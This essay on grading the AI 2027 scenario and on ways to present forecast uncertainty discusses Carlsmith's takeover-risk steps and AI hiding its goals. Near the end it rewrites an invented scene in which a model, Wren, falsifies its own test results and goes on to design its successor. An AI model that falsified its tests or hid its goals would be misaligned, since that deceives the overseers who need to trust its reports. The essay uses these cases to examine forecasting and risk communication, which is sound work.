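*AI 2027* contains more numbers, so its authors could grade it more strictly. For each quantity, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the real pace of change with the pace in the story. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, but this varied widely between quantities. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the story predicted that AI would improve from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%.

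The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. The authors averaged by category, which gives 58–66%, a less favorable result for them than averaging the 15 individual predictions. Those predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but 7 of the 15 concern computing power, which the authors consider less informative than direct measures of what AI can do.

AI's contribution to the speed of research scored only 17%. One of the graders explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mainly because the AI Futures Project had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. *AI 2027* came out before METR published a study that found AI tools slowing programmers down. AI's contribution did grow during 2025, but from a lower starting point. The project now thinks that AI was helping about as much in late 2025 as it had once believed AI was helping in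 early 2025.

In August 2026 the team raised its estimate to roughly 70–90%, and Kokotajlo used about 75% in his own forecast. Part of the increase may come from the team dropping old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, for which the story had predicted much faster progress than occurred. Dropping them is reasonable for estimating the current pace, but it means the new figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one.

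The largest error in August was about public attention to AI, which had hardly grown according to a survey. The authors wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year before. In the comments, one of them suggested that perhaps they should have left the category out, because public awareness doesn't affect how fast AI improves. The argument is sound, but nobody made it until the prediction had failed, and omitting the category would have made the calculated pace faster and the forecast earlier.

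Self-grading is weak evidence, even when the graders are candid, because each choice of metric, weight and baseline has a plausible justification, and people more easily see the justifications that favour them. The authors published a spreadsheet of their predictions and results, so others can make different choices, and some have. In the autumn of 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* estimated that reality was only about a month behind the story. In April 2026, the *AI 2027 Tracker* counted 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, and 9 as not yet testable. Its author also noticed that some dangers had arrived early. An Anthropic model had found thousands of unknown security flaws by itself, which the story's Agent-2 does in 2027.

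### A comparison with other forecasters

A scenario can be wrong because its authors were careless or because the year's events surprised everyone. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
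| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

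Like the scenario, the survey's participants predicted too much progress on SWE-bench Verified and too much public concern. They did worse than the scenario on revenue, which they underestimated by almost half. This suggests that *AI 2027* wasn't unusually reckless about 2025 by the standards of people who follow AI closely. But the comparison is only partly independent. Epoch AI wrote the review with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, which ran the survey, and most participants came through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media. If that community has a shared bias, the survey would have it too.

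The review also found that participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 made forecasts for 2025 that were about as accurate as those of participants who expected them later. A year of benchmark scores therefore does little to settle which group is right. People who agree about next year's test scores can still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about what the tests measure.

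### Forecasts that moved both ways

The authors' own forecasts became later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. The changes are easy to misread because the milestones changed as well.

The original coding forecasts were for a superhuman coder. The revised model of mid-2025 gave medians of 2029 and 2030, depending on the method. In December 2025, the team switched to forecasting an "automated coder", a slightly weaker milestone that a company reaches when it would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding was 2029, and Lifland's was the early 2030s. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 at publication to the end of 2030 in January 2026.

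In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reversed direction and published earlier dates, under the line "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" It moved the dates slightly earlier again in August, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was less than two and a half years away, or early 2029 at the latest. The November update pointed to 2027 for AI able to replace a company's human researchers.

Kokotajlo has revised his median for AGI in both directions, which is a good sign, because someone who always revises the same way should have anticipated the next revision and made it already. The size of the changes is less reassuring, since his median moved by more than two years in one direction and then by almost two in the other within about 16 months. Such moves are compatible with the wide ranges around his medians, but they show that the exact year deserves little weight.

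In the August update, the team also changed its method in a way that conceded part of titotal's case. The team described it as a huge weakness that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and that people disagree strongly about superexponential growth. Its preferred method instead started from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling of the gain (uplift minus one) every five months. On those estimates, the gain grows from 1 to 19 in about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in spring 2028.

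This answer depends heavily on present data, as titotal wanted, but the data are poor. METR had measured an uplift as low as 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, and Anthropic staff had estimated 4. With his other two numbers unchanged, starting from 1.04 gives a date of spring 2030, and starting from 4 gives autumn 2027.

Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, gave him nearly the same date. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and they feed the same larger model. The team acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, though it had tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs. Halstead instead lowered the model's probabilities of an automated coder, from 70% to 60% by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035, because they felt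 too confident.

### What one scenario can prove

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events to which they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Checking this requires many forecasts with stated probabilities, and *AI 2027* gives none for most of its events. Its numerical predictions are also correlated. If AI progress is slower than expected, scores, revenue and research speed will tend to fall short together, so 15 such predictions provide much less evidence about calibration than 15 independent ones would.

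Seeing whether AGI arrives by the end of 2027, the year in the title, won't settle the question either. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by then and another gives it 60%. If it doesn't arrive, the evidence favours the first forecaster by only two to one, because the first gave that result an 80% chance and the second gave it 40%. Alexander had described the story as faster than about 80% of the futures he expected, so he should have thought it likely that events would move at 65–90% of the story's pace. That pace shows neither that the authors were overconfident in April 2025 nor that their ranges were the right width.

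Claims about the AI's motives are even harder to check. A reader of Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading post commented that nobody can grade whether a model was aligned until something goes badly wrong. The grades so far therefore cover the parts of the story that were easiest to measure, which were also the parts the authors claimed to know most about.

The range that matters most for the rest of the story is untested. It allows AI to go from doing most of an engineer's work to surpassing people at everything up to five times slower or faster than it does in the story's 2027. The 65% and 75% figures measure progress before that transition, so they don't test this range. AI could reach the start of the transition exactly on schedule and then take ten years or two months to complete it, and either result would fall outside the range the authors called plausible.

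## Which designs could keep a scenario vivid without making it seem too likely?

Authors can make their doubts harder to miss even if they can't improve their forecasts. Psychologists, climate scientists and readers of *AI 2027* have suggested several ways to do this. Researchers have tested few of them on readers, and apparently none on readers of a long AI scenario.

| Design | Known tests on readers | Cost to the story |
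|---|---|---|
| Numbers beside the claims they qualify | Yes, with sentences from climate reports | Interrupts a scene |
| Counting futures out of 100 | Yes, with descriptions of people, and with mixed results | Interrupts a scene and needs a broader claim for comparison |
| A probability for each main step | None | Little, if it follows the story |
| Probabilities for a set of scenarios | None | Little, once the set exists |
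| Critiques beside the story | None | Competes for the reader's time |
| Companion stories with other dates | Partial, from experiments with several short scenarios | Months of writing |
| A title without a year | None | A less memorable title |
| A dated record of revisions | None | None |

### Numbers beside the words

When the AI Futures Project corrected press coverage of its forecasts, a reader advised it to choose its probability words more consistently. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, already uses a fixed vocabulary for probabilities. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. A table in each report explains the terms.

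Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand this vocabulary. They showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, a few of them reworded, and asked what probabilities the report's authors intended. Some volunteers had no help, some could open the IPCC's table with a click, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each term.

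The share of the volunteers' best estimates that fell outside the IPCC's definitions was 53% when the sentences contained no numbers and 41% when they did. Having the table made people only slightly more consistent. The volunteers also gave the lowest and highest values they thought the authors could mean. For the four main terms, only 6% of these ranges fitted the definitions when volunteers didn't have the table, and 14% when they did. The table resembles the supplements to *AI 2027* in that readers have to look up both.

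Readers also took extreme probabilities to be closer to 50% than intended. Without numbers in the sentence, their median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%, although the IPCC meant less than 10%. With numbers, the median was 17%. An author who calls a plot detail "very unlikely" as a warning may leave readers thinking it has a one-in-three chance. Confusing wording may have exaggerated the effect, since one of the three sentences with this term said it was very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent".

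The same pattern appears outside the United States. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a larger survey with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the IPCC's terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and putting numerical ranges beside the terms helped. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the ranges doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme terms. But Verma, Howgego and Padma report that only 40% of people gave matching percentages even when they could see the figures. Budescu told them that some people may have let their own beliefs about the climate influence their answers. The same could happen with AI scenarios, since many readers already have strong views about AI.

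Two of the recommendations by Budescu and colleagues would suit scenarios. One is to narrow the range when the evidence allows, because readers notice. In their experiment, people who saw narrower ranges gave answers that fitted the definitions 39% of the time, compared with 22% for people who saw the standard ranges. The other is to define the event precisely before giving its probability. Volunteers read "likely" as a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a 4-metre rise in sea level, perhaps because the hot nights were vaguer. A 40% chance of AGI by 2030 is also hard to interpret if the author doesn't define AGI.

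These studies measured whether people understood what an author meant, not whether they believed it. Numbers also slow a story down, and a number in every sentence would suggest more precision than anyone has. Authors could use numbers only for the few claims that decide how the story ends.

### Counting futures

Instead of giving a probability, an author can ask readers to imagine 100 futures like the one in the story and say in how many of them an event happens. Psychologists tried this with the Linda problem, in which most people wrongly rank "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller". When Fiedler (1988), in *The dependence of the conjunction fallacy on subtle linguistic factors*, asked for the number of women instead of the probability, only 22% of people in one experiment and 17% in another made this error.

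Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, found an even larger difference. When they asked students to rank the descriptions by probability, 83% of one group and 88% of another made the error. When they described 200 women like Linda and asked how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, none of the 20 students in one group and 3 of the 23 in another made the error.

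Part of the improvement came from asking for estimates instead of rankings, which alone lowers the error rate by about 30 percentage points. The word "probability" also mattered. When another version asked for estimates and mentioned the 200 women but kept that word, 67% of students made the error.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer argue that many people take "probable" to mean "plausible" or "credible", as it often does in everyday speech. They asked students to explain the word to someone who didn't know it. Only 7 of 39 explanations were mathematical, whereas 54 of 55 explanations of "frequency" referred to numbers or proportions. If readers of *AI 2027* understand "probable" this way, someone who calls the story probable may only mean that it makes sense. Asking how many of, say, 100 possible futures would match the story makes this misunderstanding less likely.

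However, the students in these experiments saw both descriptions, so they could notice that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Scenario readers usually see only the detailed version. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) tested that situation in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* by giving the two descriptions to separate groups. Hertwig and Kahneman disagreed about what the result would be, and Mellers ran the experiments as a neutral arbiter.

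The table shows people's average estimates, in number of women out of 100. The wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement" was meant to keep people from reading it as "bank tellers plus feminists".

| Other occupations that people also judged | Bank tellers | Bank tellers who are also feminists |
|---|---|---|
| One | 25 | 40 |
| None | 21 | 22 |
| Five, which people ranked first | 14 | 23 |

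Counting alone therefore didn't remove the error, which disappeared only when people considered a single description on its own. Kahneman suggested that comparing several items encourages people to judge by resemblance, while seeing only one makes them read more carefully. Hertwig thought the choice of other occupations could make the error appear or disappear. In the larger replication by Chandrashekar and colleagues, the error persisted in the Linda problem.

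To get the benefit of counting, an author should therefore show the broad claim and the narrow one together. For example, a box could contain two questions: in how many of 100 futures with automated coding does an AI hide its goals, and in how many of those does somebody catch it? A reader can see that the second number can't be larger than the first. This version is closer to the experiments in which counting worked, although nobody seems to have tried it with world events.

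Expressing a scenario's probability as a count also has a weakness, because nobody can inspect 100 futures the way a researcher could in principle find 100 women like Linda and ask about their jobs. "In 15 of 100 futures" is still the author's credence, and readers may mistake it for the result of a count or a simulation.

### Multiplying the steps, both ways

An author can also split a claim into steps and multiply their conditional probabilities, as Joseph Carlsmith did for AI takeover in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

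| Step, by 2070 | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build powerful AI that makes plans and understands its situation | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making an unsafe version that is still attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
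| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

Readers can see where Carlsmith's doubts are and substitute their own numbers. A reader who accepts every figure except the third, and sets that at 80%, gets a total of about 10%. In 2022 Carlsmith added that his own estimate had risen to more than 10%. Raising the first five figures by no more than 12 points each, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, would be enough to double the total.

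Yudkowsky warns that this method can make almost anything look improbable. In *The multiple stage fallacy* he describes people who list many stages leading to an outcome, give each a probability, multiply them, and get a small number. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six things Donald Trump had to do to win the Republican nomination. An even chance at each stage gives a total below 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

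Splitting a scenario into stages can make it seem too unlikely. People avoid extreme probabilities, so each extra stage lowers the total. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives an example from March 2016, when prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. That was roughly equivalent to an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of getting through the convention if he did. Many people would have called the 90% overconfident, but lowering it much would have meant disagreeing with the market. Forecasters can also make the total too low by ignoring the links between stages, or by treating a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it.

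A forecaster who avoids extreme probabilities can reach a low or a high estimate of AI takeover, depending on how the scenario is broken into steps. Suppose takeover requires six things to go wrong, and the forecaster gives each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The chance of takeover is then 0.8^6, or about 26%. If the forecaster instead lists six things that must all go right to prevent takeover, and gives each an 80% chance in the same way, the chance of preventing it is about 26%, so the chance of takeover is about 74%.

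The answer has almost tripled between the two calculations, although the forecaster has learned nothing new. For the first calculation to give 74% as well, the forecaster would have to give each of the six failures a probability of about 95%, which might have seemed reckless when considering them one at a time. Doing the calculation both ways shows how much the answer depends on the choice of list, though not which answer is right.

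Listing alternative routes instead of necessary steps can lead to the opposite mistake. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that slightly overestimating each of many routes can produce a very high total. If ten routes to takeover each have a 2% chance and no two can both happen, the total is 20%. An author who gives each route 5% gets 50%. People who argue this way seldom write the numbers down. They call the case "disjunctive", meaning that any one of many routes would be enough, and readers fill in a high probability. Scenario authors risk this when they defend an improbable plot by saying that takeover could happen in many other ways.

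None of this makes the multiplication itself wrong. Yudkowsky's bad examples include jefftk's estimate of whether cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) will work. In his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, jefftk agrees that people can misuse the method. An author can reduce the danger by using few steps, calculating the answer both ways, and comparing the totals with a direct estimate made beforehand. If the results disagree, the author should publish all of them, because the disagreement is a sign of uncertainty.

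The calculation could come after the final chapter, so it would take little away from the story. But the authors would have to publish a low probability for their exact plot, since Lifland gave the AIs' particular goals alone only a 10% or 20% chance.

### Should a set of scenarios have probabilities?

Climate scientists have disagreed for more than 20 years about whether scenarios should come with probabilities. In 2000 the IPCC published a set of emissions scenarios without them. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* the following year that users would make up their own. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on human choices, which nobody can repeat like a laboratory experiment. They feared that people would mistake experts' guesses for knowledge.

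Schneider's fear seems to have come true for a later pathway, RCP8.5. In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained that researchers, officials and journalists were presenting it as the likely result of carrying on as before, although its designers had meant it as a high-emissions case. It required coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100 and led to almost 5°C of warming, whereas policies at the time pointed to about 3°C. Hausfather and Peters wanted scenario developers to say how likely each pathway was.

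Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 the same year, arguing that it had closely matched total emissions so far and was still useful for planning up to the middle of the century. The disagreement is partly about purpose. A pathway can be a reasonable guide to 2050 but a poor one to 2100, and an engineer designing a sea wall may want to know about an unlikely extreme.

Readers may mistake a vivid, extreme AI scenario for the expected future if nobody tells them how likely it is, as happened with RCP8.5. The pathway's designers described it as a high-emissions case from the beginning, but readers overlooked the description. They might also have overlooked a probability given only in the technical papers, so it would have needed to appear wherever people used the name RCP8.5.

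Planners speak of "deep uncertainty" when experts can't agree on how a system works or on the odds of its outcomes. In 2003, Robert Lempert and colleagues at the research organisation RAND recommended that planners facing it look for policies that work tolerably well in many different futures, which doesn't require probabilities. For example, a government could check whether its defences against cyberattacks would hold up in each of CFG's scenarios. But when it decides how much to spend on a danger that appears in only one of them, it is implicitly judging how likely that scenario is, even if it never states a probability.

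CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* defines its yes-or-no factors precisely enough for forecasters to give them probabilities. A "clear front-runner", for instance, is a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors. "Powerful open-weight models" exist if the public can download a model trained with more than 10^27 calculations.

A probability for each factor would not be enough, because the factors influence one another. CFG considers an American–Chinese arms race unrealistic unless AI has automated AI research. A forecaster who gave the arms race and the automation a 50% chance each, and treated them as independent, would give a 25% chance to an arms race without automation, a combination that CFG rejected. Forecasters would have to estimate the chance of an arms race separately with and without automated research.

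A reasonable compromise is to give rough probability ranges to broad groups of futures, with a separate share for futures that fit none of them. That share shows readers that the set is incomplete and keeps authors from dividing 100% among the stories they happened to write. Authors should also label each scenario as an expected future, a worst case or a goal, since a government would use each differently. If the result depends on what governments decide, authors can give separate odds for each policy, as Kokotajlo did for Plan A, so that they don't have to predict what their readers in government will do.

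### Critics and companion stories

A climate researcher who read *AI 2027* suggested publishing such scenarios with comments from outside experts, so that readers can see where people disagree. Kokotajlo called it a good idea and said his team might do some version of it. About a hundred people had commented on *AI 2027* before publication, and Kokotajlo said that Gary Marcus had read a draft and liked it. But readers couldn't see the reviewers' doubts, and Marcus's published criticism was on another website.

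Critics can point out assumptions that a scenario's writers don't think to question, and their objections would be most useful beside the passages they dispute. In AI 2027, Vitalik Buterin's objection that the scenario assumes defences stand still could appear beside the race ending, and titotal's objection to the growth curve beside the forecast that uses it. Readers would then see a competing account while deciding whether to believe the story.

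Open Philanthropy published reviews of Carlsmith's report in which the reviewers gave their own probabilities for the same catastrophe, ranging from far below 1% to above 75%. That range makes it hard to treat Carlsmith's 5% as settled. The reviewers could be so precise about their disagreement because Carlsmith had given a probability for each step of his argument, which the plot of a scenario doesn't provide.

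Mellers and colleagues offer a more demanding model called adversarial collaboration. The two sides agree on a test, state beforehand which results would change their minds, and have an arbiter record their predictions. They then publish together, with separate discussions of limited length if they still disagree. Hertwig and Kahneman still disagreed afterward, but each accepted that the evidence had limited his claim.

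Scenario writers and a critic could do the same. They might agree on a measure of how much AI speeds up research, choose a date a year ahead, and each give odds for several results. An arbiter would make it harder for either side to decide later that the measure had been the wrong one.

Critiques leave the story intact, but many readers won't take the time to read them. Scenario writers also choose the critics and could favour weak ones. Even a strong critic might make the story more persuasive, because readers could take publication as a sign that the work had survived scrutiny. When the researcher suggested that approving comments from sceptics might reassure anxious readers, Kokotajlo thought they could do the opposite by making the scenario harder to dismiss.

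Readers of a single scenario see only one path in detail. Hirt and Markman's experiments give some reason to expect that a plausible companion story set at another date would help. But if the planned "AI 2032" repeats the plot of *AI 2027* five years later, readers may become less sure of the date while growing more confident in the rest of the story. A better companion would also change the mechanism. For example, AI might automate coding in 2027 but speed up research only slightly, because experiments still take months.

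Companions are also expensive, because the team would have to research and write another long scenario.

### The title and the record

The simplest change would be to leave the year out of the title. Critics could still check the dates in the story, but the year would no longer be in the part that most people remember. The scenario would lose a short, striking name and perhaps some readers.

Nobody seems to have tested whether a date in a scenario's title distorts what readers remember about the forecast, although it would be easy to do. Researchers could give two groups the same chapter, titled "AI 2027" for one and "The Automation of OpenBrain" for the other, and ask a week later what chance the authors had given to AGI by the end of 2027. If the second group's answers were closer to the authors' estimate, the difference would be due to the title.

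A dated record of revisions would help people who come back to a scenario after a news report. The AI Futures Project published one in January 2026, showing how Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI had changed. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021 and 2050 in mid-2022. By the time the project's scenario came out, it had fallen to 2031, and by November 2025 it was back up to 2035. Someone who followed only the news in late 2025 would have seen Lifland push his estimate later, even though it had moved 25 years earlier since 2021.

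The record also shows why authors should write down each forecast's definition, probability, date and reason at the time. The team worked out Kokotajlo's 2018 median, 2070, from the 30% chance he had given for 2040. His November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return" and his November 2023 figure was for automating 99% of remote jobs, so his forecasts may have moved partly because the question changed. Lifland no longer remembers exactly why he revised his median in January 2024 or mid-2024. Linking the record from the scenario's first page would also help, since most visitors won't search the team's blog for it.

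### One passage, rewritten

The following scene is invented. It has 44 words and no caveats.

> In March the auditors find that Wren, the company's newest model, has been altering its own test results. The director reads their report twice and locks it in a drawer. A rival will launch in six weeks. By Friday, Wren is designing its successor.

An author could put a credence, an alternative and a weak point directly into the scene:

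> In March, in about 40 of 100 futures like this one, the auditors find that Wren, the company's newest model, has been altering its own test results. The director reads their report twice. There is a one in four chance that she locks it in a drawer, although a single leak would make it public. Otherwise she suspends Wren. A rival will launch in six weeks. By Friday, Wren is designing its successor, as it would have been if nobody had caught it.

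This version has 80 words, and the average sentence has grown from 11 words to 16. It keeps all the information, but the scene is no longer vivid. The director both hides the report and suspends the model, so readers can't picture her doing either, and the drawer loses its effect because a probability appears just before it.

The author could instead leave the scene alone and put a note directly below it, where readers see it without opening anything:

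Suppose a scenario describes a new model that falsifies its tests. In 100 such futures, its writers expect auditors to catch the model in about 40. In 30 of those 40, the director suspends it. In the other 10, she hides the auditors' report and the model goes on to design its successor, as it also does in the 60 where nobody catches it. The weakest point in the story is the hidden report, because a single leak would force her to act.

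The 68-word note makes the passage two and a half times as long as the original, and readers have to wait to find out what Wren does next. A thriller with a note like this after every scene would be tiresome. Authors could keep such notes for events that change the ending, such as the discovery of Agent-4's sabotage in *AI 2027*. Ten of them would add about 700 words.

In return, readers can see how much the warning depends on the scene. Once a model has falsified its tests, the events with the auditors and the drawer have only a 10% chance, but the model designs its successor in 70 of the 100 futures, including 60 without any scandal. A critic who thinks the director would never hide the report can move the other 10 to the group in which she suspends the model. That lowers the chance that the model designs its successor from 70% to 60%, which weakens the warning only slightly.
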